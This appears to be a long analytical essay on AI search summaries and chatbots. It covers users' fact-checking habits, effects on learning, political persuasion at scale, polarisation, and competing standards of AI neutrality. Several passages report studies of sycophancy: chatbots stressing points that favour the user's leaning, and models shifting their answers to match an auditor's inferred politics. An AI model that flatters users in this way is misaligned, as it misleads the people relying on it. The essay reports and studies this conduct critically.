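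Lange advises treating a reliable AI's output as a strong reason for a belief without letting it replace one's other reasons. Users should hold back if the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, if there are signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence the system probably missed. This is sensible, but it works only for people who regularly see something besides the AI's answer, because someone who reads only the answer will seldom learn that another authority disagrees or that the system keeps making the same mistake.

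### How often people look further

People don't check the sources of AI search summaries very often. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview. They also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% for pages without one.

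These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the length and form of the query and for individual habits. But Google doesn't show Overviews at random, and the questions that trigger them may be ones a sentence or two can answer. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, after the searches took place, so some people may never have seen the Overview attributed to their search.

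An experiment can deal with both problems. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of this group either noticed no change or weren't sure. The table covers only searches for which Google would have shown an Overview.

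| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search (excluding adverts) | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, so the Overviews caused the drop in visits to other sites. The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the very top of the page, though Google's choice of position may depend on the type of question. People whose Overviews were hidden reported being just as satisfied with Google and finding information just as easily.

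Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. People in this group clicked through even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google searches of all kinds. Many of them dropped out or found ways round the extension, so the comparison is only suggestive. The paper is also a preliminary draft.

But clicks are a poor measure of checking. More than half of the searches without an Overview also ended without a click, and people who click are mostly looking for an answer, not verifying one. Overviews do clearly reduce contact with other sources. That contact can work as an accidental check, since someone who opens two pages about the minimum wage may notice that they disagree. Agarwal and Sen did not test whether people who saw fewer websites knew less or believed different things.

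### Where the 90% figure comes from

A much more alarming figure appears in a policy statement proposed on 1 July 2026 by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The statement addresses AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. A summary by the law firm Steptoe, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, quotes the statement's claim that consumers accept AI outputs "without conducting any further fact checking over 90% of the time".

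PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC took the figure from a Forbes column that cited research by Anthropic. That research was probably *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which found that users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations and didn't in the other 91.3%.

Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 4 to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, looking for 11 behaviours that the company considers signs of skilled use. "Checks facts and claims that matter" was the rarest. But the classification was based only on what users typed, so someone who confirmed Claude's answer on a government website would have counted as not checking. The sample also included requests for help with code or cover letters, where there may have been few facts to check, and left out single questions with a single answer, which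 is how many people use AI search.

Users were more critical in other ways, pointing out missing context in 20.3% of conversations and questioning Claude's reasoning in 15.8%. The figure for checking has also changed meaning as it was repeated. Anthropic counted conversations, the FTC wrote about how often consumers accept outputs, and PPC Land wrote that over 90% of *users* don't check. Someone who checks one answer in ten would do no checking in most of their conversations, but they would still be a user who checks.

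For *How people check Claude's work*, Anthropic later surveyed 129 people taking its training courses. They usually checked answers by comparing them with something external, which the conversation data would mostly miss. People who sign up for such courses are presumably more careful than most, but the biggest obstacle they reported was still not knowing enough about the subject. Hardwig describes the same problem with patients and doctors, where the people who most need to rely on an expert are the least able to tell whether the expert is right.

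### What happens to people who rely on the answers

*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total. People learned about an everyday subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had used AI felt they had learned less deeply, and their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like everyone else's. People who read the advice were less inclined to follow it. The difference appeared even when both groups had seen the same core facts, and adding web links to the summaries didn't remove it.

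Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the UK trials, in which chatbots and search engines improved knowledge by similar amounts, and the history experiment, in which readers of AI summaries did better in a quiz. Recognising a true statement is easier than writing advice from memory, and people may pick up facts from a summary without learning to use them well. Melumad and Yun's participants also had little reason to care about the gardening, and they wrote their advice straight away, so the experiments can't show whether heavy users lose anything over time.

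The MIT Media Lab study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items alone. They were about 21% more accurate with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%.

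This is close to the harm critics fear, because people still need to be able to spot false stories without an assistant. But the sample was small, at 67 people, and the study compared participants' scores with their own earlier ones, not with those of a group that spent four weeks judging news without AI. The scores may have fallen because participants grew bored or because the later items were harder.

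The MIT Media Lab also produced the best-known study of AI and the brain, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). Fifty-four people wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't accurately quote from their own essays, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

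We would expect less brain activity while a machine does some of the work, so this result isn't evidence that AI damages the brain, although people often cite it that way. To look for an effect that outlasted the tool, the researchers asked people to swap conditions in a fourth session, but only 18 took part. The study also tested essay writing, which is different from looking something up.

Surveys cover more people but can't establish causes. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) found that among 666 people in the UK, those who used AI more scored much lower on critical thinking (a correlation of −0.68). *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported thinking more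 critically. AI use may make people less critical, but people who dislike weighing evidence may also be more likely to use tools that do it for them.

The strongest experimental evidence is for shallower learning from a single session and fewer visits to other websites. The Turkish maths pupils did worse after losing their unrestricted chatbot, which shows that lasting harm is possible, at least for a skill that takes practice.

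### Writing, calculators and search engines

People have long worried that new tools would weaken memory and skills. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns that writing will make people forgetful and give them the appearance of wisdom without the reality. Parents and teachers had similar worries about calculators. Hembree and Dessart's 1986 review of 79 studies found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade. In 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that people remembered less of what they expected to be able to look up later, but a large replication project in 2018 failed to reproduce one of their experiments.

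This history is a good reason to distrust predictions of mental decline, but it doesn't show that the earlier worries were baseless. People who can write things down probably memorise less, but it hardly matters, because the written words don't change. A calculator gives everyone the same answer, anyone can verify it by hand, and its manufacturer has no stake in the result. Writing and calculators meet the conditions for reasonable trust, so people could safely lose some of the skills these tools replaced, but AI search meets those conditions only partly.

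Unlike a calculator, AI also supplies judgements. Hardwig limited his argument to propositions for which there is evidence. There is evidence on how a $15 minimum wage affects jobs, so someone who can't read economics papers may reasonably rely on people who can. But no AI can build up a record of being right about whether a fall in poverty would be worth the lost jobs, and no later event will expose a mistake. The user can then judge the source only by its interests, which are often unknown with AI search.

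In practice, readers can't easily separate an estimate from a view about what matters. A summary that ends with the claim that the benefits "probably outweigh" the costs combines both.

People have always borrowed political judgements from unions, churches, newspapers and better-informed friends. It is reasonable for a union member to follow the union's advice on wages, and doing so may save a lot of time. But the member knows whose side the union is on, while an AI's answer comes with no such indication. The danger is smaller when the system applies priorities that users have stated, because they then do some of the weighing themselves.

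### Telling dependence from delegation

Browsing logs can't distinguish harmful dependence from sensible delegation, since both produce few clicks. But people who delegate sensibly check more when the stakes are higher or after the tool has made a mistake. To test for this, researchers could plant mistakes in an assistant's answers and see whether people catch more of them in answers about drug doses than in answers about films, and whether they check more after catching one. If checking stayed equally rare in all these cases, that would suggest harmful dependence.

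Losing a skill is harmful only if people still need it. A test of whether AI causes this harm would have to run for months, compare AI users with a randomly chosen group that doesn't use AI, and measure something like the ability to judge a news story unaided. The four-week MIT study measured that kind of ability but did not make that comparison.

To test whether people hand over their judgement on matters of opinion, researchers could give each person one of two assistants that report the same facts but weigh them differently, then swap the assistants halfway through. If people's views on the minimum wage changed with the swap and they couldn't give the main argument on the other side, they would have handed over their judgement. If they changed their minds but could explain why and describe the objections to their new view, they would have been using the assistant as an adviser.

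Agarwal and Sen's browser extension could already support a simpler version. It hid AI Overviews from several hundred people for two weeks, and almost none of them noticed. A longer run that ended with a survey on a few disputed issues could show whether ordinary AI summaries, written without instructions to take a side, change what people know, what they think and whether they can explain their views.

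## Do small effects add up across a population?

An experiment measures how much a message changes the views of the people who see it. The effect on public opinion also depends on how many people see the message, how often they see it, how long the change lasts and whether they hear the opposite elsewhere.

### From one reader to the public

In the mock search experiment, one-sided AI summaries moved attitudes by about 0.25 standard deviations. Suppose the public is evenly split on a $15 minimum wage, opinions follow a bell curve, and a summary favouring the increase moves every reader by that much. Support among readers would then rise from 50% to about 60%, because many people start near the midpoint.

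Next, assume that 40% of the shift lasts, which is roughly what remained a month after people talked to persuasive chatbots. Support among readers is then about 54%, a rise of 4 points. If one person in ten read a summary, support across the whole public rises by a tenth of that, or 0.4 points.

Ordinary polls would miss a change of 0.4 percentage points, because two polls would need about 120,000 people each to distinguish it from sampling error. A change that small could still decide a very close referendum.

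The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Lasting shift among readers (standard deviations) | Support among readers | Share of public reading | Change in public support (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.10 | 54.0% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Wider reach | 0.10 | 54.0% | 60% | 2.4 |
| Wider reach, milder slant | 0.06 | 52.2% | 60% | 1.3 |
| A new summary every month | 0.17 | 56.6% | 10% | 0.7 |
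| 70% of readers see one side, 30% the other | 0.10 in either direction | 51.6% | 10% | 0.2 |

The milder slant has an effect of 0.14 standard deviations before fading, which is the difference between GPT-4o's default history summaries and Wikipedia. For the monthly summaries, I assumed that each one has its full effect and that 40% of the accumulated effect remains when the next one is read. The total levels off as the amount lost each month grows to match the amount each summary adds.

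Real shifts in opinion may not fade so steadily. At that rate, only 1% of a shift would be left after five months, but about 15% of the AI's effect remained five to ten months after the contest with debaters and canvassers. If part of each shift is permanent, repetition could have a larger effect than the table shows. But people probably move less the sixth time they read the same argument.

The effect also depends on how many people already agreed. If 80% of people already supported the increase, the same lasting shift would add 2.7 points among readers instead of 4, because fewer people would be near the midpoint. The effect depends, too, on what people would have read otherwise, since a slanted summary that replaces an equally slanted website may change nothing.

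### Most people aren't looking for politics

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, argue that fears about AI's effect on public opinion are likely to be exaggerated. Even if AI use becomes widespread, they expect most people to keep consuming relatively little political news, and they think AI will mostly reinforce what people already see and do. They also expect lasting changes in opinion to remain difficult to produce at scale. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

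The objection that small effects may not add up across a population is strong because the people who see the most political answers are likely to be the hardest to persuade. Someone who asks a chatbot about every Senate race probably has firm opinions already, while people with no view on the minimum wage are easier to persuade but seldom ask about it. Even when an answer changes someone's mind, their friends, party and usual news sources continue to influence them.

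*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this objection, separating receiving a message from accepting it. Among survey participants who had to take part, a chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher was about as persuasive.

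Getting people to talk to the chatbot voluntarily was much harder. The researchers ran adverts on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would lead to enough conversations to win about 57,000 votes.

The researchers estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. This probably makes chatbots look better than they are, because the researchers assumed that all of the chatbots' effect in the survey would carry over to the real world, but only 1% of the adverts' effect would. That 1% was the lowest guess from a panel of 12 experts. The panel's median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost of adverts to about $7 per persuaded voter.

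Later models were more persuasive than a video advert in a survey experiment, but that doesn't make people more willing to start a conversation. If the experts' 14% figure also applied to AI summaries, the 0.4 points in the original example would fall to less than 0.1.

Nyhan and colleagues make two exceptions. They expect AI to help groups with few resources produce political material and monitor people. They also think states that control AI development may build their preferred narratives into the technology. The second exception fits the evidence that Chinese state media has already influenced models' answers. This kind of influence doesn't require anyone to run a campaign.

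### Answers people didn't go looking for

AI summaries avoid much of the recruitment problem. A worker who looks up the minimum wage to check a payslip may also get a sentence about its effect on jobs. Google says more than 2 billion people use AI Overviews. Browsing data from 900 US adults showed that 58% made at least one search in March 2025 that produced a summary (Chapekis et al., *Google’s AI Overviews are hurting clicks*, 2025).

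But most of those summaries aren't about politics. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches on Google in March and April 2026. Google showed an Overview for 13.7% of them, but for only 7.5% of searches about politics. The 60% reach in the table includes everyone who reads AI summaries, whether or not they have read one about the minimum wage, so it is far too high for a single political issue.

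But the 7.5% may be too low for long-running policy questions. Trending searches tend to be short and tied to the news, and half of these were about sport. Google showed Overviews for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 84.3% of those beginning with "how". A search for "how does the minimum wage affect jobs" would probably produce an Overview, even if a search for a senator's name did not. This may be why Overviews were so much more common in the Australian study.

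Sceptics can also point out that the effects of different sources tend to cancel out, as in the last row of the table, but this happens only if the sources lean in different directions. A reader who moves from a left-wing newspaper to a right-wing one gets a different selection of facts, but switching chatbots may not have that effect. Hagendorff's argument about training models to be harmless and honest would predict that different companies' models lean the same way, in which case using several of them reinforces the slant.

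### Could opinion converge?

If everyone consults similar models, their opinions might become more alike. The evidence on homogenisation is mostly about style and ideas, not politics. In a 2025 paper arguing that language models are forming an "Artificial Hivemind", researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed just two main clusters.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) disputes that example, partly with 750 new answers from 15 models. It also objects that the original study didn't measure how varied people's answers would be. People asked for a metaphor about time might also write about rivers and thieves. Without that comparison, the study can't show that models' answers are less varied than those of the people who use them.

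Similar answers needn't be slanted, either. If ten chatbots all gave both of the Budget Office's estimates, their answers would be uniform and fair. To find a shared slant, researchers have to compare what the models leave out or stress on contested questions.

The influence of models on users could also affect later models. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models favour common ways of writing and thinking, which users pick up and which then become part of ordinary human discourse. Developers collect new training text from that discourse. If models usually discussed the minimum wage in terms of living costs, more people might write about it that way, and the next models would learn from what they wrote.

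Part of this loop has experimental support. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose the rarer parts of the original data. Those parts could include minority opinions. But other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents the loss, and developers can also correct a slant during post-training. An experiment on political feedback would have to show that a model's slant changes what people write, and that their writing then makes a later model more slanted.

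### Could people move apart?

The opposite fear is that chatbots tell each person what they want to hear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared people's choices with and without a chatbot's help. The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, in that it was 28.7 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that favoured the person's initial leaning than one that didn't. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together than those in the control group, presumably because the chatbot still gave them some points for the other side.

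The researchers then made the chatbot more sycophantic, which widened the gap to 58.7 points. That version had no significant effect on polarisation. So in this experiment the extra sycophancy removed a benefit but didn't clearly increase polarisation.

Rathje and colleagues came to a more worrying conclusion in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026). The two results may be compatible if AI leaves out opposing arguments only when it is very sycophantic. Personalisation could have a similar effect, though in Princeton's test ChatGPT's memory moved answers only slightly towards the user's party.

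In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for polarisation in 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. The data covered the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by counting phrases that each party favours in Congress, such as the Republicans' "death tax".

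Compared with the previous year's trend, liberal authors became 0.003 points more liberal after the launch, and conservative authors became more conservative by the same amount. The researchers say this is enough to push a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Such a small change can do that only because most scores are close to zero.

The result may not be due to ChatGPT. The researchers classified commenters as liberal or conservative using comments from June to December 2021, a period that includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Some commenters would have counted as partisan only because they happened to post unusually partisan comments then. Their later comments would look milder even if nothing had changed.

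The figures fit this explanation. In the comparison year, liberal authors moved 0.0029 points towards the centre. Around ChatGPT's launch they hardly moved, so the apparent polarisation comes almost entirely from the absence of that shift. The effect was also largest among people who posted least, whose average scores depend most on chance. Wang and colleagues think these people used ChatGPT more.

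Hostility fell slightly after ChatGPT launched, but it fell most among frequent posters, who showed the least sign of using it. The study found better evidence of sycophancy in replies that looked AI-written, which agreed with the post they answered more than other replies did, whichever side the replier was on. But the researchers had to infer who had used AI, and they studied only ChatGPT's first three months. They also measured what people posted, which may not be what those people believed.

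### Chatbots that reduce hostility

People can dislike the other party without disagreeing much about policy, so researchers measure this hostility separately, as affective polarisation. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested whether chatbots could reduce it. In September 2025, they had 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue with GPT-4.1, which played a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them.

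The most effective chatbot played a member of the other party who agreed with the participant. Compared with a chatbot playing a member of the participant's own party who agreed, it reduced the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by 5.3 points, from an average of 47.5. A chatbot playing a member of their own party who disagreed reduced the gap by 3.1 points. Neither conversation measurably changed people's positions on the issue, and both reductions had disappeared in a follow-up at least four weeks later.

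In a related experiment from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican, while a control group debated whether cats or dogs were better.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) found that the format matters. Its 527 participants argued for or against their own view, with a chatbot or in an essay. Those who defended their own view against the chatbot became less hostile to the other side than those who played devil's advocate with it. Averaged over all the formats, the chatbot did no better than the essay, but only 58 people wrote essays, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

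In all three studies the researchers gave the chatbot a side to argue or a party to represent, which an ordinary assistant doesn't have.

### The experiment on X's feed

To measure how an ordinary product affects opinions, researchers have to change what people see for weeks and then ask about politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this on the social network X in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed selected by an algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it.

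Among people who had been using X's chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, the share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable rose by 5.5 percentage points. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change. On an evenly split issue, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would add about 5 percentage points to one side among the people exposed, although the effect on X seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

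Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions, probably because people had followed conservative activists the algorithm showed them and still saw their posts in the chronological feed. People who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

The same problem could affect research on AI search. Hiding AI summaries from people who have read them for two years might not change their opinions, even if the summaries influenced those opinions at the start. AI search has no list of followed accounts to preserve that early influence, but a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could do so.

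No comparable study of AI search and political opinion seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest is Agarwal and Sen's two-week experiment with AI Overviews, which didn't measure opinions. Companies' chat logs record natural use over longer periods, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that they aren't designed to show whether a model's answers caused a change in behaviour.

It may already be hard to find enough people who don't see AI summaries, since six in ten US adults say they read them. Researchers could instead randomly give some people early access to a new chatbot-style search tool, then several months later compare their views on a few disputed issues with everyone else's.

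## What would it mean for an AI system to be neutral?

Anyone who calls an AI answer slanted is comparing it with some answer that isn't. The history experiment used Wikipedia for this purpose, though the researchers did not claim that Wikipedia was unbiased. An auditor needs a standard that people on different sides could accept, and there are at least six candidates:

- Each side of the question gets equal space.
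- The answer agrees with the evidence, or with expert consensus where there is one.
- The answer is close to median public opinion.
- Mirrored requests, such as for an essay supporting a policy and an essay opposing it, get equally good responses.
- People on all sides approve of the answer.
- The system refuses to take a side.

The table applies them to a mainly factual question, whether human activity is warming the climate, and to a question mainly about values, whether murderers should face the death penalty. "Two sides" means a paragraph for each side, and "refusal" means declining to discuss the question.

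| Standard | Climate: passes | Climate: fails | Death penalty: passes | Death penalty: fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Two sides; refusal (no space for either) | Yes; no | Two sides; refusal | Yes; no |
| Evidence or consensus | Yes | No; two sides; refusal | Any answer with accurate claims | Any answer with false claims |
| Median US opinion | Yes | No; two sides | Yes, narrowly | No; two sides |
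| Mirrored requests | Equally strong essays for each side | A strong essay for "yes" and a weak one for "no" | Equally strong essays for each side | A better essay for one side |
| Approval from all sides | Untested; perhaps a vague "yes" | Perhaps a plain "yes" | Probably two sides | Yes; no; refusal |
| Taking no side | Two sides; refusal | Yes; no | Two sides; refusal | Yes; no |

No answer to whether humans are changing the climate passes every test. The UN's climate panel said in 2021 that human influence had unequivocally warmed the planet, so the evidence supports a plain yes. But that answer gives the other side no space and takes a position in a dispute that still divides American voters. The standards conflict less over the death penalty, where an accurate answer that presents both sides fails only the test of median opinion.

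Evidence can't settle whether to execute murderers, but it can rule out some arguments. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty raises or lowers the murder rate. A neutral AI system would therefore not present deterrence as proven or disproven.

Median opinion gives the right answer on the climate only because most Americans happen to agree with the scientists. On the death penalty, the median depends on how the question is worded. In 2024 Gallup found that 53% of Americans favoured executing murderers, but in 2019, when it offered life without parole as the alternative, 60% chose that. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a moderate view is still a political view.

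Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model the same request from opposing political perspectives. An AI grader compares the two responses for depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. This standard is reasonable for the death penalty, but on climate change a model could offer equally strong evidence for both sides only by inventing some or withholding some. Equal treatment also doesn't make each answer balanced. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers.

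A model that refused both requests would also be treating them equally, which is a reason to count refusals separately, as Anthropic does. A refusal leaves out the arguments as well as the model's own view, and Fisher and colleagues say that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) go further and treat a model's refusal to argue a side the user has asked to hear as a failure of neutrality.

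An AI system required to leave people's opinions unchanged would have to hide the facts most likely to change someone's mind, according to Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. The philosopher John Rawls also thought that institutions could not be neutral in their effects. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts his argument that education, whatever its aims, inevitably makes society more favorable to some views than others.

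### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues propose judging neutrality by how much each side approves of an answer. They first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. A refusal might displease both sides equally, but it would fail the first step if a better answer existed.

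They tested the idea on 20 US issues, including the death penalty, by asking 7,434 people to rate answers to questions adapted from Reddit. The table shows average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three kinds of answer that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was instructed to write.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
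| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| A paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Each side did about 0.06 worse with the two-sided answer than with an answer that gave only its own case. The two-sided answer was the best of the eight tested on 12 of the 20 issues.

Here a "side" is a position on the issue, not a party. In these data, people's views on the death penalty had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative overall, so an auditor who compared only Democrats with Republicans could miss an answer that supporters of the death penalty liked and opponents hated.

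Some people object when an answer includes the opposing view at all. On abortion, switching from a one-sided to a two-sided answer cut conservatives' approval by 26%. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

Stray and colleagues asked about carbon taxes but left out purely factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect the standard to encourage accuracy because misleading arguments would lose approval, but they haven't tested this. People who think global warming is natural might well prefer a vague answer to a true one.

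### Is a left-leaning tilt unavoidable?

Hagendorff argues that training models to be harmless and honest makes a left lean almost inevitable, and that neutrality is the wrong goal. He thinks those aims fit the left better, citing research that links left-led governments to lower inequality and better public health, and left-leaning people to openness and reflective thinking. On this view, the lean that critics call a bias is a result of successful training. He thinks genuine neutrality would imply moral relativism or indifference to harm.

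The aims are politically loaded, but they don't all favor the same side. Avoiding harm could mean sparing an innocent prisoner or protecting a killer's next victim. Hagendorff also lists outcomes that the left already prioritizes, and someone who judged governments by economic growth or burglary rates might rank them differently. His argument barely considers helpfulness, the third usual aim of such training, although being helpful can mean writing the conservative essay a user wants. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but shifted right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. That looks more like adapting to the audience than a fixed ideology.

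For honesty, Hagendorff relies on an experiment that Fulay, Brannon and colleagues reported in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They trained small reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones. They removed the political content they found in the training data, then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. The left-wing statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

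Hagendorff suggests that this happened because the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate matches the liberal position. The results by topic don't fit that explanation well. The lean to the left was about 0.07 points of reward on climate change but 0.23 on labour unions, where there is no scientific consensus about which side is right. On the death penalty, right-wing statements scored 0.15 points higher. Fulay and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, and their models were tiny by today's standards. The experiment gives some support to the idea that training a model for truth can give it a political lean, but not to the idea that it must do so on every issue.

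Post-training may not be the cause of the left lean. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes it to the training text, partly because models from different developers lean the same way, but similar post-training could also explain that. Fulay and colleagues cite work by Santurkar's group in which models leaned further right before post-training than after it, which supports Hagendorff's view that post-training is the cause.

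Even if some tilt is unavoidable, it can be reduced. In the approval study, GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.12 higher with liberals than with conservatives. When the researchers told the same model, without retraining it, to give each side a paragraph, the gap fell to 0.01. Hagendorff himself accepts that neutrality "might be approximated".

Models that present both sides might be a counterexample to his view. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports on a model that gave balanced answers to all 84 political prompts. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have found a left lean because their questionnaires forced models to agree or disagree. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which used Swiss referendum questions, also concludes that the measured bias depends on the test used.

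Balanced answers refute the claim that an aligned model must take the left's side whenever politics comes up, but they don't show that the model has no underlying preference. In *The Neutral Mask*, a classifier applied to the model's internal activity still detected partisan structure and placed the model slightly on the Republican side. An answer that presents both sides can also favor one of them, for instance by giving the best argument for that side and the second-best argument for the other.

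A weaker version of Hagendorff's claim holds. An honest model will agree more often with one party if the other rejects well-established evidence, such as the evidence that humans are warming the climate. But this doesn't determine what a model should say about the death penalty, or about how much to spend on cutting emissions.

### Settling for approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues agree with Hagendorff that full neutrality is impossible. Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance, and nobody can be sure of a developer's intentions or foresee all the effects of an answer. Because models generate words partly at random, even a system that is balanced on average will sometimes produce a slanted answer. Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth approaching, and they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that it "can be a matter of degree".

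They describe eight approximations of neutrality. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering, present all reasonable viewpoints, or answer and disclose its bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own views, or come with a published account of its leanings. The last approximation is a market of systems with different biases, which helps only if users know what the biases are.

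Some of these definitions are incompatible. When ChatGPT's memory moved its answers towards the user's party in the Princeton test, it became less neutral if neutrality means treating all users alike, but slightly more neutral if it means reflecting each user's views. Giving related information can also be slanted. Fisher and colleagues imagine someone asking what share of a budget should go to schools. A reply that gives only the current share may sound like an endorsement of it.

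Much of the conflict disappears if the standard depends on the type of question. Under Goldfarb and colleagues' rules, a "should" question, such as one about the death penalty, needs a balanced answer, a request to argue one side needs a one-sided answer, and a question with a false premise needs a correction. An answer also fails if it treats strong and weak evidence as equal, so the climate question gets a plain yes.

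Two experts applying these rules agreed fairly well on whether answers were neutral (0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less on which way the non-neutral answers leaned (0.65). Goldfarb and colleagues work for or with Forum AI, a firm that does such evaluations, so they have an interest in showing that the method works.

Someone has to decide how an AI system should answer each kind of question. When Fisher and colleagues tested models, they decided that questions about universal human rights needed direct answers and that questions about political opinions needed several viewpoints. The death penalty fits both categories, since many opponents consider it a violation of the right to life. Fisher and colleagues also give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as an example of a question their sorting procedure might handle badly.

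### Many viewpoints and false balance

Presenting all reasonable viewpoints is often called pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to score an answer's pluralism against a reference set of viewpoints that people support or consider defensible. Coverage is the share of the reference set that appears in the answer, and validity is the share of the answer's viewpoints that belong to the reference set.

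Suppose the reference set for the death penalty contains five arguments: retribution, deterrence, cost, the risk of executing the innocent, and the view that the state should never kill. An answer that gives three of them and adds one that nobody holds has 60% coverage (3/5) and 75% validity (3/4). A model could raise its coverage by listing every argument it can generate, but its validity would fall.

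Whoever writes the reference set largely determines the score. If the set contains every view that many people hold, an answer about climate change has to include the claim that the warming is natural. If it contains only views that fit the evidence, including that claim lowers the answer's validity. Stray and colleagues lean towards including views based on how many people hold them, arguing that a view with enough supporters is no longer fringe and that excluded groups may turn against democracy. These are good reasons to tell readers that such a view exists and why people hold it, but not to present it as equally likely to be true.

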